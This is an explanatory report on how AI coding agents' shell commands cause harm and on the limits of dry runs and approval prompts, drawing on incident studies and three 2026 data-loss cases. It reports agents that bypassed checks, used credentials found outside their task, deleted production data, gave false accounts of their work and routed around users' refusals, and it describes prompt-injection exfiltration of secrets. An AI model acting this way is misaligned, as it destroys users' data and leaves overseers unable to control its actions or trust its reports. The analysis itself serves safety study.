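Some programs offer a dry run, which reports what they would do without doing it. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would remove, and `rsync --dry-run` lists the files it would copy. `make -n` prints the commands in a recipe without running most of them. In Wu and colleagues' destructive workspace, `make -n clean` would therefore print a command that deletes the source code, a deletion that users can't see from the text `make clean` alone.

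A dry run's reliability depends on the program that performs it. GNU's `make` still runs certain lines under `-n`, including any that the Makefile marks with a plus sign, so previewing an untrusted Makefile can do damage. A dry-run option for `setup.py` would offer no protection, because the script's own code would have to obey it. Dry runs can also mislead when one command depends on another. `make -n clean` deletes nothing, so a subsequent `make -n` finds the old build still in place and may report that there is nothing to do, although running both commands for real would rebuild the whole project.

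Previews can also be too long to read. A list of three files is enough to answer Ana's question, but a list of four thousand needs a summary, such as a count for each folder and a separate mention of anything that isn't a log. If a model writes that summary, the user is again relying on a paraphrase, though one based on the actual files. Diffs have the same problem when a command rewrites hundreds of files. Neither a file list nor a diff shows what a command reads or sends over the network, which is the main danger in the `cargo build` example.

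The only faithful way to preview a command that runs unknown code is to run it where it can do no harm and record what happens. Wu and colleagues' system does this and passes the record to a second model, which decides whether to allow the command. In one case, the command was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks the project's dependencies. The trial run showed that the script read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and then tried to connect to outside addresses.

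### Are the explanations accurate, and do they help?

Neither shai's documentation nor Anthropic's description of the Ctrl+E feature reports how often the explanations were right or whether people who read them made better decisions. The requests and design arguments above show why explanations might help, but they don't establish that model-written ones do.

Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command but different code behind the command. Approving models that relied on text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. Giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not the blocking of harmless tasks, while giving it the observed effects reduced both. A paraphrase is a kind of prediction, so this suggests that paraphrases of opaque commands might make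 readers more cautious but no better at telling harmless commands from dangerous ones. However, the readers in this experiment were models, and the tasks were designed so that the command's text was uninformative. A paraphrase should do better for a command like the Codex script, whose text does determine its effect.

A direct test would give people pairs of similar-looking commands, one correct and one faulty. Some participants would see only the command. Others would also see a paraphrase from an explainer that knew the request, a paraphrase from one that did not, or a preview. The test would have to count refusals of correct commands as well as approvals of faulty ones, because an explanation that made every command sound dangerous would prevent harm only by leading people to reject them all. It should also include some wrong explanations, because a user who would have spotted the misplaced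 `-delete` might approve the command after reading a confident sentence about old log files.

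## How commands run by an agent do harm

Ana's faulty `find` command answered a request she had typed seconds earlier. But an agent working through a longer task can run dozens of commands that nobody requested individually, and any of them can do damage even if the task is harmless. Commands do damage for different reasons, which affect how likely a user is to notice the danger at an approval prompt.

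### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager action is meant to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose Ana asks an agent to commit her changes (record them in version control), and the project's automatic checks reject them. The agent then completes the commit by running `git commit --no-verify`, which skips the checks, without her permission. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped verification. In another, an agent met a login error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic says such actions are hard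 to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

An honest mistake is a misjudgement of what a command will affect. Docker, a company that sells software for running programs in containers, describes a case in which Claude ran this command during routine maintenance:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are project folders. The shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. Because of the last two characters, the developer lost years of files, family photos and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes a similar accident, in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, left the name unquoted and deleted the home folder instead.

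These two categories overlap. Anthropic blames overeagerness for an agent's deletion of branches (separate lines of work) from a remote Git server, but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a command's output, and the model treats them as its user's. Since a command's output goes back to the model as text, planted instructions reach it along with the user's request. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of a project's documentation, and one page contains an instruction to send the `.env` file, which holds the project's passwords, to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, it uploads the file with `curl`, a command that transfers data over the network. Ana can replace the passwords, but the attacker still has whatever else was in the file. The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied include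 leaked secrets and an attacker who gained lasting access to a machine.

The fourth source is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that "we don't currently see this in practice", and that it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. This was the company's own assessment of its models at the time, and it has since released several more, including those involved in the August loss described below. Later in 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* mentioned agents that had hacked other companies' websites, but attributed this to their focus on their tasks. That would make them overeager rather than misaligned in Anthropic's sense, though a remark in a news article is weak evidence.

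Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, but a person at an approval prompt would find some cases harder to catch than others. `--no-verify` is easy to see but also easy to excuse, and `~/` is easy to miss at the end of a list of folders. An upload of `.env` has nothing to do with a summary, so an attentive reader has a good chance of stopping it if the command shows the upload instead of starting a script that performs it. A misaligned model would be the hardest case, because it could choose commands that look harmless.

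### The 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, which are mostly bug reports. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

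The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. To label impact and cause, they analysed 100 reports by hand and defined the labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the agent's labels for the other 190 and refined the definitions as they went. A reviewer who starts from a plausible label may be inclined to accept it, so small differences between categories should not carry much weight.

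The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits:

| Aspect | Share of the reports that give this information |
|---|---|
| Operation | 44% overwriting, 39% deletion, 17% leaks of secrets |
| Reach | 42% outside the project: 15% system files, 14% user files, 13% secrets |
| Agent's reaction | 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, 11% gave a false account |
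| User's awareness | 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, 8% remained unaware |
| Recovery | 31% easy, 29% with substantial effort, 40% not recoverable |

Overwriting is slightly more common than deletion, but people who check commands for danger tend to look for `rm`. The agents replaced source code with placeholders, cut files to zero bytes, or overwrote real content with generated data. A redirection with `>` can do any of these without a word in the command that suggests data loss.

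Agents did much of the damage outside the project during ordinary work. One agent removed the entire set of build tools while trying to fix a missing header file (a file the compiler needs). Another corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted it along with the login tokens it contained.

The agent's own report is an unreliable guide to such damage. In one case, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Zhong and colleagues describe the 11% as lying, and their examples include invented test results and recovery steps. These false accounts don't show that the models had goals of their own, since a model can also produce a false statement by mistake.

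Of the reports that mention recovery, 40% describe losses that users could not fully recover. This consists of 23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss, such as work that the user had not yet committed to version control. The percentages exclude the rest of the 207 reports, which don't mention recovery.

### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues assigned causes in all 290 reports to three roles:

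| Role | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), policies that did not suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval prompts with too little information (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, so the average report involves about 1.7 roles. The harness has the highest count, 218, partly because the study counts both the model and the harness as causes when the model issues a destructive command and the harness fails to stop it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most accidents began in the harness.

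The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 of the wrong actions, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27, again with overlaps. Agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. The actions that went beyond the task resemble Anthropic's category of overeager actions, and the incorrect uses of tools resemble its category of honest mistakes, but wrong goals could belong to either. Zhong and colleagues have no category for a misaligned model.

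Among reported cases, wrong actions outnumber prompt injections by about six to one. Real injections may be more common than this suggests, because users don't report attacks they don't notice, such as one that makes an agent silently send a password to a stranger. But security researchers look for such attacks and publish them even when nobody has been harmed, which raises the number reported.

The 56 reports of instructions not followed cast doubt on a common precaution, telling the agent at the start what it must never do. In 38 of them, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, the harness had removed the instruction while shortening a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can take in. A more obedient model would not help in those cases, and the user may see no sign that the instruction is gone.

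The most common safeguard failure, with 77 reports, was that rules for the harness's built-in tools did not apply to the shell. An agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool read it with `cat`. Filters on command text failed in 52 reports, and sandboxes, which restrict what a command can reach, were a poor fit in 41.

In 80 reports, or 28% of the total, the harness ran actions without asking because the user had set it up that way. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another 31 reports involve the uninformative approval prompts discussed earlier. Not all of the remaining reports involve a user who read and approved a clear prompt, because some harnesses let agents write to project files without asking, and many of the reports describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

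### What the reports cannot show

The 290 reports are not enough to calculate a rate of harm per session or per approval prompt, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble or how many losses went unreported. The same reports could be consistent with harm in one session in a thousand or one in ten million.

The report counts also can't be used to rank the harnesses. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but the difference could be due to more users, riskier tasks or a busier public bug tracker. GitHub issues make up 71% of the collection, so it probably over-represents harnesses whose users report problems on GitHub.

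The percentages also depend on who chose to report an incident. Someone who lost a home folder is more likely to post about it than someone who restored one file from Git, so the 40% figure for unrecoverable harm is probably too high for accidents in general. The 83% figure for people who noticed immediately is almost certainly too high as well, because people don't report losses they haven't noticed. Nearly a quarter of the cases behind the impact figures (49 of 207) are demonstrations, which reflect what researchers chose to attack. The oldest reports concern models from early 2024, which made mistakes that newer models may not make.

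The collection is better evidence of how harm happens. One well-documented report is enough to show that an unquoted `~` can make someone lose their home folder, so the details of each case matter more here than the totals. Three losses from 2026, all after the collection ends, are documented in enough detail to follow step by step.

### 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project, which TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes as software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs and told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

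The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that is really a pointer to another folder, in this case to the live project. TechRadar's two articles give no literal commands, but together they establish the sequence:

1. The agent found that the project's own script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the old mirror in place.
2. It wrote a separate script to clear out the old mirror.
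3. It ran the script, which went through the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there as well. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 were the ones it was meant to remove.
4. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, "I broke something."

Sources explain the third step differently, though both explanations could be true of the same script. According to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was written in Python and was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of pointer. This is plausible, because Python's standard test for a symbolic link returns "false" for a junction. TechRadar writes that the script protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders nested below them.

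Version control didn't help because the script also deleted the folders where Git keeps stored versions and history. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but it didn't contain the files' contents. A copy on GitHub would have been out of the script's reach, but the developer admitted to not having used GitHub properly.

Neither TechRadar article mentions an approval prompt. If Claude Code asked before the third step, it probably showed a short command, such as `python clean_mirror.py` (an invented name), and no reader could have found the danger in it. A prompt at the second step could have shown the script itself, but a careful reader would have been reassured by a check that seemed to keep it from following links. To find the fault, the reader had to know both that the mirror contained junctions and that the check missed them.

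Even a list of the files to be deleted could have been misleading, because a path that passes through a junction begins with the name of the mirror, so every entry would have seemed to be in the right place. Only the total, 55,550 files instead of 7,332, would have looked wrong.

The agent also had a clear instruction to leave the originals alone. Based on the information available to it, it may well have followed that instruction, since the script targeted the mirror. This was what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, and repeating the instruction more firmly would not have prevented it.

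The developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, is the only source for the case, including the figures and the agent's message. The news articles retell it. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, puts the claim in the conditional, which French usually uses for unconfirmed reports.

### A test that deleted what it was protecting

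The second loss happened in August 2026 to Sebastien Guillemot, a developer annoyed by how much agents left in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder in `/tmp` and delete it when the agent finished. Fable proposed extra code to avoid deleting folders still in use, and Guillemot replied that the result was far too complicated.

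Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to less capable models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test to confirm that the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` or the user's home folder. The script correctly identified both as dangerous. The test's cleanup step then deleted the home folder, because the test used the same variable name for the folder under test and the folder to clean up.

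Tom's Hardware does not reproduce the code, but a few lines of Bash with invented names show how such a mix-up can work:

```
dir=$(mktemp -d)
for dir in /tmp /home/ana; do
  check_is_refused "$dir"
done
rm -rf "$dir"
```

The first line creates a scratch folder and stores its path in `dir`. The loop then sets `dir` to `/tmp` and then to Ana's home folder, and checks that the script refuses each. The last line is meant to remove the scratch folder, but `dir` still holds the path of Ana's home folder from the loop, so the line deletes everything in it. This version would leave `/tmp` untouched, as the real test did.

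We again don't know whether an approval prompt appeared. Guillemot stopped the process before it finished, so he noticed something was wrong, but this doesn't show whether he had approved the command. Unlike in the junction case, finding the error required no hidden facts about the machine. If the harness had shown the whole test, a reader could have found the error by following one variable from top to bottom.

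Few people would have done so, because `rm -rf` and the path of a home folder are warning signs in most commands but are expected in a test of deletion safeguards. A paraphrase such as "checks that the cleanup script refuses to delete protected folders" would describe the purpose correctly but make the reader less likely to examine the last line. A real test would also be much harder to check than the five-line version above, because it would probably have many more lines between the loop and the cleanup.

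Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed, since Fable 5 does better than Opus 4.8 on coding tasks. This is conjecture. Fable 5 might have avoided the repeated name, but its coding results do not show that it would have.

The sequence of events and the 700 GB figure come from Guillemot. He had no daily backup, but recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

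### The PocketOS database

The third loss is the best documented, because the company that received the command has also described it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. For this it needed an API token, a credential that lets a program give orders to an online service. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS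 had created that token to add and remove domain names. The agent then ran a command of this form:

```
curl -X POST [address of Railway's API] \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" \
  -d '{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
```

`curl` sends a message to Railway. The second line supplies the token, and the third contains the request to delete the volume with that identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

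In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the entire account and that the deletion took effect at once. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, during which the user could have undone it. Railway has since added that delay to the API.

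People working without an agent faced the same danger. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that the `volumeDelete` operation was immediate and permanent.

The two companies' accounts conflict on some points. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently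 in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane is the main source for what the agent was supposed to be doing and for the claim that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The reason for the deletion is even less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the command.

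If the explanation is right, the PocketOS agent's command was both overeager and an honest mistake. The agent apparently used a credential it happened to find, which is Anthropic's example of overeager behaviour, and treated a shared resource as belonging only to a test, which is Anthropic's example of an honest mistake.

Crane's complaint that there was "no confirmation step" refers to Railway's API. He doesn't say whether Cursor showed him an approval prompt. If it had, a careful reader would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake than in the other two cases, because the command contains the word `volumeDelete`, and deleting storage is a strange response to a credential problem. But the command didn't show that the volume held production data or that the token gave access to more than domain names, so someone who shared the agent's assumption about staging might still have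 approved it.

An earlier chance to intervene came when the agent searched for a token. According to Zhong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, Cursor by default lets its built-in tools read files inside and outside the project without asking. If the agent used those tools and PocketOS had kept the default, the user would not have been asked to approve the search, and the agent would have had the credential before it proposed the deletion.

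## What a "yes" authorises

Suppose Cursor had shown an approval prompt before the PocketOS deletion, and the user had selected "yes". The user would have allowed the command, but it is much less clear that they would have consented to losing their customers' bookings, which the command didn't refer to.

Confirmation is a form of consent, and the argument that it makes delegation to an agent safe has six premises:

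1. The harness asks before the command takes effect.
2. The user reads the question.
3. The user understands what the command will do.
4. The user can tell whether that effect fits the task.
5. The harness runs what it showed.
6. The agent respects a refusal.

If all six hold for every command, and the user refuses whatever doesn't fit, then the agent does nothing that the user would have objected to at the time. The argument fails if any of the six is false. For example, reading a command carefully doesn't help if the request for confirmation comes too late.

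Software can guarantee that it asks before running a command, runs exactly the text the user approved, and doesn't run a command the user refused. The user still has to read the command, understand it and judge whether it suits the task. Tools can make all three easier, but even a careful reader can't tell from the text `python3 setup.py` what the command will do, and many people read less carefully after dozens of approval prompts.

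### Guarantees that products do not always give

A tool reliably asks before running a command only if the harness enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction like hers is only text, which the model may not follow.

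A permission setting should be stronger, but users can't always tell what it does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The researchers connected the Claude chatbot to a Gmail account and set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log listed the action as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude's reply was that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times. An unsent draft does little harm, and a person who asks for a draft has arguably agreed to one. But no setting made Claude ask every time, since the only other options were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

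In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, it offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent questions can create an appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks. They could examine these products only from the outside, and the products may have changed since.

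Consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it, but users of Claude Cowork couldn't take back permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had given it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

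If a harness shows a description of a command instead of the command itself, the user may approve something different from what runs. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents that work through a browser or a remote desktop. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and the step itself. In one case, the list of activities said that the agent had clicked 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A shell harness can avoid this by showing the literal command and passing exactly that text to the shell. This guarantees only that the text is the same, and the command's effect still depends on which files exist when it runs.

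### Old branches and the wrong job

A case from Anthropic's incident log shows how hard it is to tell what a user has authorised. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern matching some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

Developers who use Git usually have a local copy of the project and share a remote one with their team. `git branch -d old-login` deletes a local branch, and Git refuses if the branch contains work that nobody has merged. `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes the branch from the shared server without that check. The request fits both commands. Anthropic doesn't publish the one that the agent issued, but it could have looked like this:

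```
git branch -r | grep 'feature/' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete
```

The first part lists the remote branches. `grep` keeps those with `feature/` in their names, `sed` removes the server's name, and `xargs` passes the remaining names to the delete command. A user who reads and approves this has agreed to delete something from the server, but unless they also studied the list of branches, they don't know how many match or whether colleagues are still working on them. They asked for old branches and may not notice that the command doesn't check their age. If it deletes a colleague's unmerged work, the harness has recorded a "yes", but the user never agreed to that loss in any ordinary sense.

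In the other case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose Ana's job is called `shop-train-v2` and a colleague's is called `shop-train-2`. The approval prompt might show `kubectl delete job shop-train-2`, where `kubectl` is a program that controls a cluster. The command is short, easy to understand and does the kind of thing Ana asked for. She will catch the mistake only if she remembers the exact name of her job.

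This case also shows that the list needs another premise, that the user has the right to give permission. Ana can't give permission to delete a colleague's job, however carefully she reads. A more useful approval prompt would list both jobs with their owners and let her choose the one she means, which is easier than checking the agent's guess before answering yes or no.

Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place, would block both deletions. Anthropic instructs that model to interpret permission narrowly. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't cover a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. One earlier approval of a similar action doesn't establish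 a pattern.

Applied literally, the rule about the agent's own choices would stop almost everything, since even the dot in `find .` is a choice Ana never made. The model therefore has to judge which choices matter. According to Anthropic, in most of the dangerous actions it wrongly allowed, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. A person at an approval prompt usually knows what they meant, but often doesn't know what the command will affect.

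### An action, a kind of action, a plan or a goal

A user can give permission at four levels of generality:

| Permission for | Example | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Run `git branch -d old-login` now | Nothing |
| A kind of action | Delete local branches when necessary | Which branches, when and why |
| A plan | List the merged local branches, then delete those on the list | The exact commands, and what to do if one fails |
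| A goal | Clean up old branches | Everything except the intended result |

A user can approve a goal, a single action or a kind of action, and permission for one does not carry over to the others. Permission for a goal does not cover every means of reaching it, so a request to "free some disk space" does not authorise deleting the user's photographs. Approving one deletion does not authorise the next. Users often permit a kind of action by choosing "don't ask again", but that does not establish the purposes for which the agent may use it.

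This last gap causes trouble even when the agent stays within every technical limit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. A harness that checked only file paths would have allowed the changes in both cases, because the agents had permission to edit those files, even though the changes went beyond the goal.

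Approving each action separately doesn't necessarily keep an agent within its assigned task either. Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of them outside the task. In the group that wrote standing rules, 148 of these extra actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them when asked. Some of these approvals may have been mistakes, but the count doesn't show how many, because a user who understands an extra action and wants it can validly extend the task by saying yes.

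### What a "no" rules out

Refusals also have a scope. Suppose an agent proposes `cat .env`, which would print the project's passwords, and the user refuses. The user may object to displaying the file on the screen, to reading it at all, or to any solution that needs a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean, because a tool should behave differently depending on whether the user has rejected one action or a whole approach.

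The harness can reliably enforce only the narrowest reading of a refusal, by not running that command. If the agent next proposes a short Python script that opens the same file, the harness treats it as a new command and shows another approval prompt, unless a stored rule lets Python scripts run. Similarly, one interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on working, apparently by another route. Salerno and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a violation, because agents are supposed to look for another way when a user blocks one. The interviewee complained that it was impossible to tell whether the new route respected the refusal.

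When the second model in Anthropic's auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. The harness can enforce this limit, but an agent that works around the block on its second attempt never reaches it, and whether the agent follows the instruction depends on its model.

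A user can reduce the ambiguity by explaining the refusal. "Don't change anything on the remote server" rules out far more than a bare "no" to one `git push`, although it still works only if the model follows it.

### Commands, plans, checkpoints and results

If the agent asks about each command, nothing runs until the user has seen the exact text and approved it. But the user sees each command in isolation. Deleting one branch may look reasonable even if the agent is about to delete forty. Frequent questions also make an agent less worth using. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' first study would rather have done the task themselves than check every step.

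When a tool asks the user to approve a plan, the user sees the purpose and order of the steps before any of them runs. But a plan in ordinary language leaves out the details where many errors occur. The developer who lost 48,218 files had specified a sensible plan, but the agent wrote a faulty script while carrying it out. Agents also change their plans as they learn more, and the user's approval doesn't automatically cover the new version.

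Approving a plan means more if software makes the agent follow it. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets coding agents build and run scientific computations on shared clusters. An agent can be set to wait for a yes or no before actions that change something, such as writing a file, running a command or submitting a workflow. A workflow is a graph of jobs with defined dependencies. The underlying Pegasus software assigns these jobs to particular machines and adds data transfers and retries. Submission is a natural point to ask for approval because the steps are already written down, even though one "yes" can start a large computation, such as an image reconstruction with 31 computing steps. The paper's case studies show that the system works as designed, but they don't measure how well users judge the workflows they approve.

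Asking the user to approve a command's result gives them the best information, because they can inspect what the command did. But it prevents nothing unless the user can undo the changes or the tool has kept them separate from the real files.

Checkpoints within a task are a compromise, and Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put them. They had noticed that people deal with an agent's errors in a regular way. A person looks at the outcome, searches from the beginning for the first wrong step, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. If each step takes about the same time and has the same probability *p* of being right, their formula for the expected time from the last verified step *i*, with the next check after step *j*, becomes:

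```
T(i, j) = c + p^(j-i) · R(j)
            + Σ p^(m-i-1) · (1-p) · [ d·(m-i) + k + r·(j-m+1) + R(m-1) ]
              (summed over m = i+1, ..., j)
```

Here *c* is the time for a check, *d* the time to inspect one step while searching, *k* the time to explain a correction and *r* the time to redo one step. *R(x)* is the least expected time still needed once the user has verified step *x*. The first line covers the check and the case where every step since *i* was right. The sum covers each possible position *m* of the first error. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

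In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so it had only about a 34% chance of getting all eight right. If the error is in step 2, the agent has to redo seven steps when the user checks only at the end, but three when the user also checks after step 4. If the error is in step 8, the agent redoes one step either way. The earlier check then only shortens the user's search from eight steps to four, which may not make up for the time it took.

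In the main study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

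These results support checking during a long task instead of only afterwards. They provide little evidence about whether checkpoints are as safe as asking before every command, because participants didn't try that alternative. The model also assumes that users notice an error when they check, but participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

The larger problem for shell commands is that the model accounts only for time. It assumes the agent can redo a wrong step, but a deleted folder can't be recovered without a backup. A checkpoint after the deletion is too late, even if that is the most efficient place to check. In the shell, an approval prompt should therefore come before any command the user can't undo, however reliable the agent has been. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work.

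### Who is responsible for an approved command

Asking the user is standard practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026. Of the systems, 15 ask users to approve actions as they arise, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies. Wang, Li and Tian take these counts as evidence that companies have found human participation more reliable than automatic judgement. But the counts show only what companies have built. Companies may also use approval prompts because they are easy to add and because, after an accident, the company can point out that the user said yes.

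This puts the user in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. A user who approves `python clean_mirror.py` and loses a project fits the description well, because the approval prompt gave them formal control over a script whose fault they had almost no chance of finding.

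Record-keeping can make this worse. In PegasusAI Studio, every agent runs under the user's own identity, so the cluster's scheduler treats the agent's jobs as the user's. This usefully limits the agent to the user's rights and lets the facility trace each job to a person. But the job carries the user's name whether they designed it or approved it after a glance.

The reply to Elish's objection is that someone has to hold authority over the machine, and the user is the right person. The best reason, given by Wang and colleagues, is that some decisions depend on facts the user never stated, such as which old logs Ana still needs. A more capable model can't deduce a fact that isn't in its input. Wang and colleagues also argue that planted instructions that mislead one model may mislead the model guarding it.

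Their appeal to industry practice is weaker. They report that none of the 21 systems relies on a model to judge actions against the user's request, but by March 2026 Claude Code, one of the products they discuss, had an opt-in auto mode that does much the same. Their argument from missing facts doesn't depend on how many systems do this.

It is also compatible with Elish's objection. Only Ana knows which logs she needs, which is a good reason to ask her about them but not to make her check a script for faults or blame her for missing one. Each party should be responsible for what it could have controlled. The makers of a harness can ensure that it asks for confirmation first, runs the text it showed and blocks a refused command, and they can choose to display the number of branches or the owner of a job. The user can be responsible for reading the screen and stating the task. Others can also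 reduce the damage. For example, the delay Railway added to its API protects customers even if nobody read the command carefully.

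## How carefully people read approval prompts

An approval prompt protects users only if they read the command before accepting it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same announcement said that a second model, the approval classifier, would answer these prompts for users by default. The company blames approval fatigue, which means that people pay less attention when they have to answer many prompts. Developers may face dozens or hundreds a day.

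Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

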